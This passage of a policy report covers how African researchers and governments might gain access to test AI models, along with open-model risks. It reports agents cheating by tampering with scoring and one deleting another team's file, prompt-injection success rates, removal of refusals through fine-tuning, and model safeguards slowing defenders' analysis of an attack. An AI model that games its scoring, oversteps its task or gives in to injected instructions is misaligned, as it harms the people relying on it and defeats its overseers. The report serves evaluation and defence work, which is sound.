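Anyone with money and an accepted card can test the public version of most closed models, but that version's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. The models that attacked Hugging Face had weaker cyber safeguards than the public versions because OpenAI had reduced them to measure the models' abilities. An evaluator who wants to separate a model's abilities from its safeguards needs special access, preferably before release.

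Brookings suggests that African researchers earn this access by becoming experts in something developers need. They could test models in languages that developers neglect, or design stress tests around African conditions. They could also form organisations with common standards, so developers could rely on their results.

The weakness of this plan is that a developer can buy the expertise without giving anything back. Anthropic has paid crowd workers to attack its models, as Brookings notes, and it could hire Yoruba speakers in the same way. African evaluators would need to offer something that freelancers can't, such as knowledge of how a hospital in Ibadan works or an independent judgement that a government will trust.

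Governments have more bargaining power because they are customers. Thigo said that African countries are among the heaviest users of systems such as ChatGPT and that scientists there need access to models to evaluate them. He wants procurement rules and negotiating tools to help governments deal with companies worth trillions of dollars. The panel suggested including safety benchmarks and audits in contracts. For instance, a health ministry could require a supplier to let a local university test each new version in the country's main languages before clinics switch to it.

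Brookings also proposes negotiating model access in international AI agreements. Kenya has gone furthest in this direction. It has a seat in the international network of government institutes and a joint declaration with Anthropic, but neither guarantees that Kenyans can test models before release. When the network tested AI agents, Singapore ran the models on Kenya's tasks.

The shared institute that Orembo and others want could also negotiate for the whole continent. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports that Scott Timcke backed the idea at a webinar. Chinasa Okolo, who works on AI policy at the United Nations, told the February panel that African institutes should not simply copy the American one.

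Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a new model before release and now sometimes get only five days. One person would need about three weeks just to translate the student's 500 questions, so African evaluators would need to have their translations, speakers and payment arrangements ready before a company offered them access.

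Researchers can also get more limited access to closed models through public contests, which require no agreement. The testing company Gray Swan runs competitions in which people attack AI models for prizes, and it has paid out more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Contestants can test closed models without paying for an API, but Gray Swan keeps the models anonymous during the contest, so a contestant who finds a weakness using Zulu prompts may not know which model has it.

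### The safety cost of openness

The features that make open models useful to researchers also help people who want to cause harm. Anyone can fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't take back copies that have been downloaded. Özcan and colleagues point out that licences offer limited protection. Researchers linked to the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open models, though the licence forbade military use.

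People can also weaken a model by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect this. Adapting models for African languages carries the same risk. For example, a team that fine-tunes a model on Hausa farming advice may also make it more likely to explain how to poison a well. The team should repeat its safety tests in Hausa and English after every round of training.

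An African study raised the possibility of much worse misuse. Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI and colleagues examined Moremi Bio, an AI agent for biology, without its usual safeguards. They concluded that such systems could be misused and need stronger technical protections and better governance. The study is also evidence against the common assumption that African researchers care only about local or immediate harms.

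#### How open models behave as agents

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its tracker, which compares models on 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures how often an AI agent cheats at a task, for example by tampering with the scoring. In another case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that a different team was using. The results come from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

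| Models | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The open models cheated far more than the best closed ones, but the two worst models were closed. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, used a headline that described open models as "faring worst", which is wrong for this benchmark. The estimates are also rough, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

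Open models did much worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of giving in to at least one of 15 different attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had a 64.7% chance, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The closed Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance.

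It is easier to compare these figures as rates per attack. If every attack were independent and had the same chance p of working, then:

chance of at least one success in 15 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

On that assumption, p is about 17% for Nemotron, 7% for Kimi and 0.16% for Gemini 4 Argon. Real attacks vary in strength, so these are rough averages. But a clinic that let an agent built on Kimi read messages from strangers would be taking a serious risk unless it added other protections.

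Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it behave worse. The developers of these open models probably put less work into safety training, or tested it less. Comparing Gemma with a Gemini model of similar ability would help separate the effect of openness from the effect of the developer.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It lets anyone reuse its published results but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. African researchers therefore can't translate those questions into Hausa. They may be able to translate the 12 further benchmarks that Gray Swan is developing with Nvidia, which are meant to add to the open resources for testing open models.

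#### Releasing some models but not others

Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide how open to make each model. The most capable models would stay closed, or go only to selected users, until tests showed that the developer could manage the risks. They note that some of the most downloaded open models are about 400 times larger than others, so a single policy makes little sense.

Requiring researchers to apply for access to larger models would leave most African safety research unaffected, because a fine-tuning experiment in Zulu needs only a model with a few billion weights. It would affect people who study dangerous abilities, and Dounia's experience suggests that an applicant in Nairobi may face more doubt than one in Oxford. The scheme would be fairer if it reserved places for evaluators outside the countries that build the models.

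### Defenders need capable models too

People who defend computer systems often have to ask a model the same questions an attacker would. OpenAI's models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the models' safeguards slowed the work. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Axios reported.

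One incident isn't enough to show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, who can also download GLM 5.2. Companies could also solve the problem by giving trusted defenders versions with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but this helps only the organisations that companies and governments choose to trust. When the Commerce Department partly lifted its restrictions on 26 June, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

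A bank in Lagos or a hospital network in Kampala is likely to be far down such a list. If it were attacked, its staff could respond at once with an open model, provided they had already downloaded one and practised using it.
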